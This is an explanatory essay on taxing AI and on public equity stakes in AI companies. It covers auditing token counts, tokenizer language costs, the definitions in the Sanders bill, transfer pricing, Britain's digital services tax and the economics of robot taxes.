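Casar points out in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026) that AI companies already meter use to bill their largest customers. A tax office would still have to verify these measurements. Irwin and colleagues propose doing this in three stages, with each later stage handling cases that the earlier ones cannot settle.

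1. The cloud company that runs the model checks the count from outside. It keeps its own logs of token use, and tax officials compare these with the developer's report.
2. Officials apply a standard rate. They work out how many tokens a typical request uses for each type of model and each language, and charge the developer on that basis if its reported figure is suspiciously low. Norway has long used standard prices in a similar way to tax oil.
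3. An auditor inspects the system itself, with access to the process by which the model generates its output.

Irwin and colleagues concede that the methods for outside checks and standard rates don't exist yet, so for now officials would have to inspect the system. Developers would resist this because their models are valuable trade secrets. Outside checks would also be weaker for the developers that own the data centers they use, because the plan would place the same duties on the combined company, which would then be checking itself. A standard rate based on an average would be wrong for most customers, because a short answer may use a few hundred tokens while an agent that works all day may use millions.

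Research on audits has so far focused mostly on protecting customers from overcharging. The same text can correspond to several sequences of tokens. A model may produce the word "Morocco" as one token, and a dishonest provider could report it as three, "Mor", "oc" and "co". The customer sees the same word and can't tell. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test for an auditor who can see the probabilities with which the model chooses each token.

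The auditor sends the provider a series of questions. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, and compares this with the number the provider reported. A running score starts at 1 and grows when reported counts are too high. Once the score passes 20, the auditor concludes that the provider is misreporting. In experiments with several open models, the test caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest one.

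A tax office would need to detect underreporting, because a company that wants to pay less tax reports too few tokens. That would lower the company's score in this test instead of raising it. Officials would need a version that detects missing tokens, or they could compare the company's tax return with its customers' bills. *Token Inflation* (2026) also found that dishonest providers could evade three recent methods for detecting overcharging, including a statistical test by Velasco and colleagues.

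Customers also cannot see many of the tokens. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and providers usually charge for these steps but show only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example with 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens, in which the customer could count only about a ninth of the output tokens billed.

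Signed records could help detect calls that someone leaves out altogether. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the provider signs a receipt for each call to a model, and separate records of the same calls can reveal any that are missing from the bill. The checks took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, which is short enough for everyday use. For tax purposes, this is more promising than a test for inflated counts, because an official would be looking for missing calls. But the provider and its customer may both prefer a low count, and then neither has a reason to supply the missing record.

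### The same text, different counts

Even an honestly reported token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) ran the same 1,997 English news sentences through seven tokenizers for widely used models. The one for the latest Claude models produced 84,000 tokens, and the others produced 52,000 to 54,000. With a fixed charge per token, a Claude user would pay roughly 60% more for identical text.

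A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid most of this difference if Claude's price per token were correspondingly lower. It would not help a customer who writes in a language other than English. Serval found that French takes 31% to 58% more tokens than English for the same content, and Khmer takes 2.4 to 14 times as many, depending on the tokenizer. According to *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Bengali takes 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 times as many with two open ones. Providers usually charge the same price per token in every language, so a token tax would add a surcharge on speakers of Khmer or Bengali.

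Irwin and colleagues would set separate standard rates for different languages. They worry less about tokenizers, because the tax would encourage developers to use fewer tokens and, they argue, less energy. But a developer can also lower the count by adding longer pieces of text to its tokenizer's vocabulary, which could let its model do the same work with fewer taxable tokens.

To make manipulation harder, Casar suggests measuring both tokens and the computing power used to process them. A company that packed more text into each token would still use a similar amount of computing power. A combined measure would be harder to manipulate than either alone, although lawmakers would have to decide how much weight to give each.

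Irwin and colleagues prefer tokens to computing as a measure of displaced work. In their example, a developer makes its model more efficient, so that 1,000 tokens of website code require half the computing. The code replaces as much human work as before, and a tax on tokens would stay the same, but a tax on computing would fall by half.

This argument has two weaknesses. The proposed tax is a percentage of the bill, so if competition forces the developer to halve its price, the tax on the same number of tokens also halves. AI agents can also come to need fewer tokens for the same work. If one agent needs 100,000 tokens to settle an insurance claim and its successor needs 20,000, a fixed charge per token would raise 80% less per claim, even though the successor replaces the same hours of a clerk's work.

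### Models that companies run themselves

An insurer can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work, and run it on its own computers. It then buys no tokens, so officials have no provider's bill or log to compare with the insurer's tax return.

To close this gap, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced AI chips, along with hardware that reports how a chip is used. A register might locate a large private data center, but it would be less useful for finding smaller models that run on ordinary equipment. A chip's workload alone also wouldn't show whether the chip was settling claims or checking its owner's accounts for fraud.

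Casar's bill treats open-weight models differently. A company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). So the insurer would owe the tax if it replaced clerks with the model, but apparently not if the model helped them find errors. For these companies, a tax designed around tokens and sales again depends on why payroll fell, a question that employers in New York left unanswered on their layoff notices.

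### Use or displaced work

A token count measures how much AI a company uses but, like a sales figure, doesn't distinguish automation from augmentation. Under a token tax, an insurer would owe the same amount on a billion tokens whether it used AI to replace its clerks or to help them. The tax would also be the same for a billion tokens of legal analysis and a billion tokens of casual conversation if the price were the same.

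Even when AI does replace workers, the tax collects little of what their employer saves. The bank in the earlier example pays $50 million a year for AI software and saves $450 million. At Casar's starting rate of 3% of revenue, the software company would owe $1.5 million on that sale, or about a third of 1% of the bank's saving. A higher rate would raise more money, but the tax would be the same on a $50 million sale to a bank that kept all its employees.

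A token tax can give a government revenue that grows with the use of AI, and Casar notes that it would raise money even if AI companies had not yet made a profit. As a qualifying test for a public equity claim, however, a token count would mostly identify large sellers of AI, which the Sanders bill already does with a sales figure.

### What a trial would have to show

Syed and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages would be approximate, especially in work such as software engineering, where people and AI revise each other's output. They propose a standard way of sampling Shapley values, combined with safe-harbor rules that protect companies from penalties if they follow a prescribed accounting method. Sampling shortens the calculation because an analyst can average over some of the possible orders instead of all of them, but it does not show what the company would have produced with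 combinations it never tried. Safe-harbor rules would make the tax more predictable, but the percentages would be partly a legal convention.

They also expect companies to label automation as augmentation, or to split automated tasks among many small programs to stay below a threshold. They propose using software to audit the register's logs, securing the logs so that nobody could alter an entry later, and protecting the system against false data and attacks meant to shut it down. This might work against a company that hides machines. It would not help much against false labels, because a tamper-proof log also preserves misleading entries, and even a complete record of a machine's activity doesn't include the reason a company stopped hiring.

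A convincing trial would need a measure of AI's contribution that doesn't depend on the logs. Suppose a delivery company introduces AI dispatch at 20 of its 40 depots, chosen at random. After two years, the difference in output and working hours between the two groups would show the AI's average effect, including jobs that the company never filled. Two teams of auditors would estimate these effects from the logs alone. Their estimates would have to be close to the measured difference and to each other. In the example from Syed and colleagues, two teams whose estimates were ten percentage points apart would disagree by $12,600 a month, a fifth of the tax.

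The company's accountants should then try to lower the bill by regrouping programs, relabeling tasks and changing tokenizers, while the depots operate as before. If the bill fell substantially, the measure would depend too much on how the company keeps its records. Researchers could test tokens as a measure by checking whether the depots that used more tokens also lost more hours of human work. Even good results would apply only to deliveries at first, and would leave out drivers who lost their jobs at a competing company.

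## Defining an AI business and locating its profits

A government does not need to measure automation if it defines a class of AI businesses and takes shares in all of them. Officials then have to determine what a company makes or sells, not what its customers do with it. The Sanders bill takes this approach and would levy half the shares of any company whose AI business brings in more than $200 million a year. A company that only develops AI models is easy to classify. But large technology companies use the same engineers, data and computers for AI and for everything else, so officials would have to decide which activities count as the AI business and how much of the profit to attribute to them.

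### Four kinds of AI business

A business qualifies under the U.S. Senate bill if what it does is "related to" AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. The bill does not define artificial intelligence.

A site is an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also qualifies, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts of power and has either liquid cooling or server racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. An inspector could check this from the electrical plans, but the definition would also cover a site with this equipment that a company used to forecast the weather or mine bitcoin.

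Computing infrastructure means chips, and products that contain them, that "will be used" in an AI data center or to train or run models at scale, so whether a product counts depends on the buyer's plans. A network switch counts if it goes to an AI data center but not to a hospital, and a manufacturer that sells through a distributor may not know where its switches will go.

AI services are the development, distribution or sale of a model that took at least 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) calculations to train. The Treasury, with the Commerce Department, would adjust this threshold every year to account for improvements in training methods. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with half the computing, the threshold should fall to 5 × 10²⁴. Officials would have to estimate the improvement even though developers keep many of their methods secret.

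Advanced robotics covers mechanical systems that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks partly or wholly without direct human control. Companies that research or build such machines qualify, but companies that use them don't. A company that makes self-steering tractors might owe half its shares, while a farm that replaced its drivers with those tractors would owe none.

AI services are probably the hardest category to define. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a company that adapts someone else's model is a developer, and whether it matters if the original model is open-weight. Some companies get the behavior they want from a model by writing careful instructions, without training anything. Under the bill, a software company that builds an insurance tool on a rented model might count as a distributor of that model or only as a customer. If it is a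 distributor with enough sales, it owes half of its equity.

Faivre and Cen expect companies to respond to almost any such line by relabeling their systems or making small design changes. A company might call its internal work something else to avoid a tax on AI activities, or split into several specialized companies to avoid a tax on AI companies. The bill partly addresses splitting by adding together the AI sales of companies under common ownership. It has no similar rule for models, so a developer might replace one model above the training threshold with two smaller ones below it.

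A government could avoid technical definitions by relying on a company's own marketing. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would use marketing claims as evidence, but Faivre and Cen suggest making them the test. If a company advertises an AI product, for example, the government could tax everything its data centers do. This would discourage exaggerated advertising. The test would work better for a small tax than for a levy on half the company, because few companies would accept such a large levy in order to advertise AI.

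Mistakes about these definitions would be expensive. The bill's $1 million penalty applies to companies that file no return. A company that files but hands over too few shares would have to raise the public's stake to 60%. A company with a million shares would then issue 1.5 million new ones instead of a million.

### Separation within 90 days

Many companies would qualify because of one part of their business. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, would require them to separate that part within 90 days of the bill becoming law, or of crossing the threshold if they do so later. Bernie Sanders's Senate office says the separation is meant to ensure that the public receives a stake in the AI business.

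After the separation, the AI company could not have any other kind of business. It could not own shares in a company outside AI, lend to one or form a joint venture with one, and the two could not share a director or senior officer. No company with another kind of business could own it either, so a parent company would have to sell its shares in the AI business or give them to its own shareholders.

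These rules, read literally, go further than a breakup requires. A chipmaker that gives a hospital 60 days to pay is extending credit to a business outside AI. An insurer that invests in the AI company's shares might count as an owner with another business and have to sell them. Regulators could interpret the rules more narrowly, but the bill has no exception for either case.

The tax falls due when the separation is complete or when the 90 days end, whichever comes first. If the separation takes longer than 90 days, the separate AI company that owes the shares may not exist when the tax falls due.

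Companies often could not avoid the levy by moving abroad. Suppose an Irish company buys an American AI developer and pays with its own shares. The United States would treat the Irish company as American if the developer's former shareholders ended up with more than half of it. It would do the same if the combined group's managers worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of the group's employees, payroll, assets or income were there. A group that already did substantial business in Ireland could escape both rules.

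These provisions cover companies that leave the country but not competitors that were always foreign. The levy applies to "any corporation or partnership", which on paper could include a Chinese developer, but the Treasury has no obvious way to make such a company issue shares. The U.S. Senate's official summary describes the targets as the largest AI companies in America. An American company would then face a levy that a foreign company selling the same service would not.

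### A search company with AI in every product

A hypothetical search company earns $100 billion a year from advertising. Its AI models rank the search results, choose the advertisements, translate web pages and filter spam. It trains these models itself, well above the bill's threshold, and runs them in its own data centers. It doesn't sell AI to anyone.

On a narrow reading of the bill, the company has no AI sales and owes nothing. On a broad reading, its search business is "related to" the development of a large model, so all $100 billion counts and the public should receive half of the whole company. Sanders's plan to separate AI from the rest lies between these readings, but it requires someone to identify an AI business within a company that has never had a separate one.

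The models, chips and data centers would presumably go into the AI company. But the same data centers also store people's email, and the engineers who improve the ranking model also design the search page. The records of what people search for and click on are even harder to assign, because the search service produces them and the models learn from them. Faivre and Cen similarly ask whether the electricity used for a search is related to AI if the search produces data that later trains a model.

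Suppose the company settles all this and finds that the AI side costs $30 billion a year to run and the rest costs $40 billion, which leaves a profit of $30 billion. The new AI company sells its services to the search company, and the price determines which of them earns the profit. The table assumes investors value the AI company at 20 times its yearly profit. All figures are in billions of dollars.

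| Yearly price of the AI services | AI company's profit | Search company's profit | Value of the public's half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| 45 | 15 | 15 | 150 |
| 57 | 27 | 3 | 270 |

The technology and the advertising are the same in every row. Each additional $1 billion in the yearly price adds $10 billion to the value of the public's shares.

Tax officials face the same question when two parts of a multinational company trade with each other, and they have several ways to set a price. They can add a normal margin to the seller's costs. A margin of 10% gives $33 billion, but this method treats the AI company as an ordinary contractor and leaves all profit above the normal level with the search company. They can look for the price that unrelated companies pay for the same product, but nobody else buys a model built to rank this company's results. They can also divide the joint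 profit by each side's contribution. An even split gives $45 billion, but earning the profit needs both the models and the people who search, so each side can claim most of it. The ledger that divides a delivery company's output between couriers and machines has the same difficulty.

The owners would prefer profits to go to the search company. If the parent gives the AI company's shares to its own shareholders, they will own all of the search company and, after the levy, half of the AI company. Moving $1 billion of profit from the AI company to the search company would cost them $500 million and earn them $1 billion. The managers could therefore sign a ten-year contract, before the separation, for the AI company to supply the search company at a low price. A new contract on such terms would be harder to arrange once the companies have separate boards and the public holds half the votes in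 the AI company. But the bill has no rule for contracts signed before the separation, apart from a general power for the Treasury to write regulations.

The problem is much smaller if the government taxes AI profits instead of taking shares. Faivre and Cen mention that the government could make companies report the profit that comes from AI or put AI in a dedicated subsidiary. Both methods still require a price for what the AI part supplies to the rest of the company, but an error changes one year's tax bill rather than the public's permanent stake.

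### Earlier taxes on a single activity

Since April 2020, Britain's digital services tax has taken 2% of the revenue that large groups get from British users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. A group pays if its worldwide revenue from these services exceeds £500 million and more than £25 million of that comes from British users. The first £25 million from British users is exempt. Because the tax is on revenue, officials don't have to divide up profits, but they still have to decide which revenue counts.

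The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* (2022) examined the tax's first year. The tax raised £358 million from 18 groups, 30% more than forecast, and cost only £6.3 million to set up. Five groups paid about 90% of the total. Tax officials had cut their forecast by 20% because they expected some groups to reorganize to reduce their bills, but they saw no sign of this.

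Officials were much less accurate about who would pay. They first identified 31 groups that might owe the tax and eventually reviewed 101, which together had 216 online services. Of the 20 groups they had expected to pay, 11 concluded that they owed nothing. Six of the 18 that did pay were missing from the first assessment. In September 2022, about a year and a half after the tax year ended, officials were still talking to 46 groups.

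Small differences in a business model can decide whether revenue is taxed. In a hypothetical example from the National Audit Office, a social media company offers its users a game made by another company. The sale is exempt if the social media company buys the game and resells it, but if it lets users buy directly from the maker, it is running a marketplace and owes the tax. An AI levy could depend on a similar detail, such as whether a software company resells access to a model or passes its customers on to the developer.

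British officials had found no lost tax by the time of the investigation, but they had concentrated on helping groups work out what they owed and had not audited the data behind any group's return. The National Audit Office recommended that officials check returns against contracts and internet traffic and estimate how much tax was going unpaid. Until someone does this, the good record shows mainly that large companies filed returns and paid what they calculated they owed.

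The low rate also makes Britain a weak test for an equity levy. A group with £1 billion of covered revenue owes 2% of £975 million, or £19.5 million, and a reorganization might cost more than that. A company that stood to lose half its shares could spend billions on lawyers and restructuring and still be better off.

The UK government still intends to remove its Digital Services Tax once countries agree on a global solution, according to HM Treasury (2025). In its *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), the government acknowledged "some evidence" that parts of the tax had raised consumer prices, as City AM reported in *Big Tech pays up as Reeves keeps digital tax*. A one-time levy in shares is less likely to raise prices because it doesn't make each sale more expensive.

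The United States has also tried to isolate the profit from one activity, but for a tax break. From 2005 to 2017, companies could deduct part of the profit they made by producing goods in the United States, up to 9% in the later years. They had to separate this profit from the rest, and they had reason to describe as much of their business as possible as production. In 2013, a federal court in California accepted that a company assembling gift baskets from purchased food and wine was a manufacturer. The tax authorities disagreed, and two years later they proposed a rule to exclude gift baskets. An AI levy would reverse the incentive, and companies would argue that as little of their business as possible is AI.

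### Where the profit ends up

Even a perfect definition of an AI business would cover only the profit those businesses keep. For example, a bank might replace 5,000 employees, who cost it $500 million a year, with software that costs $50 million a year. The software company rents computers from a cloud company, which buys chips. Suppose the money divides as follows, in millions of dollars a year.

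| Company | Receives | Pays to the next company | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 50 | 30 | 18 | 2 |
| Cloud company | 30 | 14 | 12 | 4 |
| Chipmaker | 14 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The three companies together make a profit of $15 million, and the developer, whose product replaced the employees, keeps the least. A levy on developers alone would give the public half of a company that earns $2 million from this sale. The Sanders bill also covers data centers and chips, so it would apply whichever of the three companies earned the profit. That coverage is a good reason for definitions that otherwise look too broad.

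The other $450 million stays outside the levy, whether the bank's shareholders keep it or competition passes it on to customers through lower fees.

Market values show where investors expect AI profits to go, but not where they have gone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), eight large technology companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40% of the market value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They include the chipmakers Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron and the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Their market value also includes businesses such as Apple's phones and Amazon's shops, so it overstates how much value depends on AI.

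AI spending so far has favored suppliers. The Congressional Research Service estimates that large American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Chipmakers and builders book that money as sales right away, while the companies that spent it have to earn it back over years. Some of the gain to AI's users is a loss to other businesses. AI that writes code has reduced revenue at certain software companies, and investors sold shares in those companies in 2026.

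### A simulated country that imports AI

Much of the profit may also go abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses Britain as the example of a country that buys its AI from foreign owners, and compares the taxes such a country could use. The simulation follows 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world over 600 periods. Every payment one of them makes is income to another, so no money can appear or vanish.

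In Wossnig's model, robots work alongside people who do routine jobs, and AI works alongside people who do mental ones. Wossnig sets the course of automation in advance, with machines' share of routine tasks rising from half to about 95% and their share of mental tasks rising from half to about 99%.

The crucial assumption is that an AI model is scarce, so its owner can charge more than it costs to run. Anyone can build more robots, so competition pushes the return on them down to an ordinary level and eventually lower. Wossnig sets the AI owner's extra charge, an economic rent, at a quarter of the value added in mental work, or about 13% of the country's output. This rent leaves the country every year as a license fee, which local companies deduct as a business cost, so ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing.

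| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on license fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The levy on AI revenue has a lower rate than the robot tax but raises more than twice as much. It also slows the transfer of ownership, because the foreign owner has less money left to buy local companies. Moving the AI's computers abroad doesn't change the levy, which depends on where customers use the AI.

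This result is partly due to the levy's larger base. A 10% levy that raises 3.7% of output falls on about 37% of output, whereas the robot tax falls on about 10%. The rent is only 13% of output, so the levy mostly taxes other income from AI. The levy applies to value added by AI plus the rent, not to gross sales as its name suggests, so its rate is not comparable with Britain's 2%.

The ranking holds when Wossnig varies the rent from 10% to 40% of the value added in mental work, and when the software that controls robots also earns a rent. But it depends on the rent existing, which Wossnig describes as an assumption about the future because the leading developers were losing money. If competition removes the rent, foreign ownership falls toward zero without any tax, but a tax would also have nothing to collect.

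The foreign owner can also respond by booking the fee in a low-tax country. When a levy and a tax on license fees are both in force, this cuts revenue from about 7.6% to 5.3% of output. Wossnig concludes that the levy needs strict rules on where companies record their income. The search company's cheap supply contract would have the same effect inside one country.

The simulation supports different policies for the United States, where many leading AI companies are based. There, the rent stays in the country and goes to residents who own capital, so wealth becomes more unequal. On a scale from 0 (every household owns the same amount) to 1 (one household owns everything), inequality reaches about 0.60 instead of 0.54. A 5% yearly wealth tax brings it back to roughly 0.54, because the owners live where the government can tax them.

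Households pay part of the wealth tax by transferring shares to the state, which is the closest the simulation comes to a public equity claim. The shares change hands at book value, with no fall in price and no dispute about their value. They are shares in the economy as a whole, so the government never has to decide which companies are AI businesses. For the AI levy, the simulation supplies AI income as a known number. Wossnig acknowledges that how to separate the rent from ordinary profit in real accounts is contested, and that a tax office would have to use substitutes such as revenue.

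## How a test based on automation changes what companies do

A company that knows how officials decide who owes shares can change its behavior before they decide. If the public's stake grows with automation, owners who buy a new machine give up part of the company in addition to paying for the machine. The stake works as a robot tax, a rule that raises the cost of automated work relative to human work, even though the company pays in shares. Economists have argued about robot taxes since 2017, and much of their reasoning applies here.

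### Robot taxes since 2017

On February 16, 2017, the European Parliament called for common rules on robots but rejected a proposal to tax their owners and spend the money on retraining displaced workers. The next day, the news site Quartz published an interview in which Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued that when a robot takes over a factory worker's job, the government should collect a robot tax similar in amount to the income tax the worker paid.

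The evidence that robots reduce tax revenue is mixed. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, studied 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. They found that the spread of robots was associated with lower tax revenue until 2007, but found no effect after 2008. A company that buys robots still pays taxes on its profits, its sales and the wages of its remaining workers.

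South Korea came closest to putting the idea into practice, though it reduced a tax credit for automation equipment rather than taxing robots. Since 2002 it had let companies subtract part of the equipment's cost from their tax bills. Yoon's *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* described the new government's August 2017 plan to cut this credit. From 2018, medium-sized companies got back 3% of the purchase price instead of 5%, and large ones 1% instead of 3%. Small companies kept their 7%.

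In *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026), Braun and four co-authors found that after Korea cut the credit, robot installations in Korean industries fell by 28% relative to the same industries in Japan. Within Korea, installations fell more in industries where more companies lost part of the credit.

A 28% drop is a very large response to a price increase of about 2%. Cheng and colleagues' estimate for Chinese manufacturers implies that a 2% increase would reduce automation by about 7%. The difference may partly be explained by the fact that purchases of new robots can swing more than the number in use. But the Korean government also changed several other taxes at the time, and Japanese installations vary a lot from year to year. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

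The effect on jobs depended on how easily a company could raise money. Companies that could raise money easily hired more people, and their sales and profits improved, which suggests that the credit led them to buy robots that were not worth the cost. Companies short of money cut their investment without hiring. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that affected companies increased employment, but in the 2026 version the average effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

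An equity levy takes no cash, so it would not reduce a company's budget as the Korean cut did. But it could make raising money by selling new shares harder. The argument has continued in Korea, where an opinion piece in The Korea Times (2025) rejected both robot and token taxes and urged the government to restore the investment credit to 10%.

### The case against taxing machines

Suppose the bakery spends $100,000 a year packing bread by hand, and a machine could do it for $90,000. A 20% tax on the machine raises its cost to $108,000, so the bakery keeps packing by hand. The government collects nothing from the tax, and packing the bread takes $10,000 more a year in labor and materials than necessary.

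The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees generalized this point in 1971. They proved that under certain conditions a government should not tax the inputs companies use in production, even if all its other taxes distort people's choices. It should let companies produce as cheaply as they can and then tax what people earn or consume.

A robot tax may also fail to help workers. Employers might replace robots with natural resources instead of people, as Marginal Revolution's *Should we tax robots* (2017) points out. A government that wants companies to employ more people could subsidize wages without deciding what counts as a robot.

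The proof by Diamond and Mirrlees requires a government with enough separate taxes to influence every relative price, including the pay of each kind of worker. Real governments usually apply one income tax schedule to everyone, and most of the economic arguments for a robot tax start from this limitation.

### Workers who cannot retrain

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) divides workers into those in routine jobs, such as packing, whom robots replace, and those in non-routine jobs, such as engineering, whom robots make more productive. In its model, the government wants to support routine workers but can see only what people earn, not what work they can do.

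If the government bases support on income, it can't be too generous, or high earners may cut their hours to qualify. Suppose a packer earns $20 an hour and an engineer $100, and the government supports anyone who earns $40,000 a year. The packer works 2,000 hours to earn that much, but the engineer could work 400 hours, take the rest of the year off and collect the same support. A robot tax raises packers' pay relative to engineers' pay, which makes cutting hours less attractive to engineers, so the government can afford to be more generous to packers.

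Young people can still choose an occupation, and fewer of them will train for non-routine jobs if the government makes routine work too comfortable. Rebelo and colleagues assume that older routine workers cannot change occupation. The best robot tax in their model is therefore temporary. In the 2020 version of the study, it is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third, then zero because the older workers have retired. VoxEU published rates of 7%, 3% and 1% from an earlier version.

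A government would find this plan hard to keep to. Once young people have chosen their occupations, they too cannot change them, and the government would again want to tax robots to help those in routine jobs. The plan works only if people believe that the government will not do this. The reason for the tax also differs from Gates's. In the model, automation increases total tax revenue, so the government has no lost revenue to replace.

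Other estimates are also low. Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive the best tax from evidence on how robots affect different people's wages, with few assumptions about how the economy works. Their estimate is 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* They also show that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, finds that a government should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheap. But he also finds that a better income tax achieves most of the benefit, and that treating robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, look only at the long run and find that the best rate is zero, because the harm to investment outweighs the benefits.

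AI may reverse the pattern because it takes over cognitive work, which has usually paid better than manual work. According to *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes worthwhile when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. A tax's effect on inequality also depends on how the government spends the revenue. In the model from *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a tax on capital such as computers and robots reduces inequality in the short run if the government divides the revenue equally among everyone. The tax reduces inequality less if the revenue subsidizes wages, and increases it if the revenue subsidizes AI.

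Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo give a different reason to intervene. They think the US tax code already favors machines, which leads companies to automate some jobs where a machine has little or no real advantage. Their study, as summarized by Hötte and colleagues, combines a model of automation with US tax rates and shows how a tax reform could raise labor's share of income. Rebelo and colleagues put the effective US tax on robots at 1.8% after the 2017 tax reform, while payroll taxes alone are 15.3% of most wages.

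If the tax code favors automation in this way, a robot tax corrects a distortion instead of creating one. But the government could get a similar result by reducing payroll taxes, which would not require it to measure automation. The argument may also apply only to the United States, because Hötte and colleagues found that tax rates on labor and capital stayed roughly constant in most European countries.

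### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood accept the efficiency argument for the near future but not for every future. In their first stage, AI does most of the work and people still do most of the consuming. Taxes on wages then bring in too little. If *L* is labor's share of national income and *ε* measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

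*L* / (1 + *εL*)

With *ε* at 0.5 and a labor share of 60%, the limit is 46% of output. US taxes are about 25% of output. A wage tax could not raise that much if the labor share fell below about 29%.

Korinek and Lockwood would then tax consumption, including services that robots provide to households, such as cleaning. They would mostly leave factory robots untaxed, because taxing them discourages productive investment. A robot tax becomes useful in this stage if evasion or other practical problems limit how much the government can collect by taxing consumption.

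They allow one other exception, from work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. A robot tax can encourage inventors to develop machines that help workers instead of replacing them. This is valuable when compensating workers afterward is costly, but it stops working once human labor has lost most of its economic value.

In the second stage, when human consumption is too small a tax base, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital, including their robots. They compare this to a harvest because taking too much now leaves less to tax later. In their simplest model, the best yearly rate depends only on how impatient people are and is about 4%. In a variant where AI grows quickly and people are less willing to postpone consumption, it is about 11%.

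They place public wealth funds before either stage. A fund that buys shares with tax revenue can benefit from AI's growth without measuring automation or discouraging investment in machines.

The economist Matthew Weinzierl is less worried about efficiency. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he points out that most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits, although standard theory advises against it. He thinks these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, which may be worth more than the investment the taxes discourage. The same could be true of a public stake in AI companies, but a stake of equal size in every large company might do as much for legitimacy as one that depends on automation.

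### Why each company might automate too much

In all these arguments, only taxes or inequality can make a company's own choice of machines inefficient. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) that competition itself can cause too much automation. A company that lays off workers keeps all the savings, but those workers spend less at every company in the industry.

Suppose seven identical companies pay 100 for each task that a person does, and AI can do the task for 30. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost income through a new job or public support, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each layoff then reduces the worker's income by 70 and the industry's sales by 0.5 × 70 = 35. The company that automates the task loses a seventh of those sales, or 5, and its competitors lose the other 30. Because the company also saves 100 − 30 = 70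 by using AI, it expects to gain 70 − 5 = 65.

In this example, the extra cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from 0 for the easiest task to automate to 100 for the hardest. Each company automates until that cost reaches 65, so it automates 65% of its tasks. If the seven companies decided together, they would count the full loss of 35 and stop at 35% of tasks, and all of them would earn more.

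Companies that agreed to automate less would each have a reason to break the agreement, because each earns more by automating 65% of its tasks whatever the others do. A company without competitors would stop at 35%, since it would bear the whole loss itself. The gap between these two levels widens as more companies compete.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then suppose that workers receive part of the profits. Their payouts fall along with the industry's profits, so workers spend less and sales fall further. On balance, each company loses more from its own layoffs, so it automates slightly less. If workers receive half of all profits, companies automate about 64% of tasks instead of 65%. Even if workers receive all profits, companies still automate 61%, because workers spend only half of that money in the industry and most of that spending goes to other companies.

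A public fund that paid its income to people with the same spending habits would have a similar effect. But a public stake of half of every company would reduce automation by little more than one percentage point, so slowing automation is a weak reason to create one. The stake would still give people income, which is a separate purpose.

In the same model, a tax on profits leaves automation unchanged, because a company that keeps 90% of its profit still prefers the most profitable choice. However, the contrast with worker ownership comes partly from how Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set up the two cases. A 10% profit tax paid out to workers moves the same money as a 10% worker stake, but in the model the tax payments are a fixed sum, while payouts from the stake rise and fall with profits.

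In their analysis, only a tax on each automated task closes the gap, and it must equal the loss that a company imposes on its competitors. In the example the tax is 30, which doubles the cost of using AI. Tax estimates for workers who cannot retrain range from zero to about 5%. The right tax varies so widely across these models that a government cannot use them to decide how fast a public stake should rise with automation.

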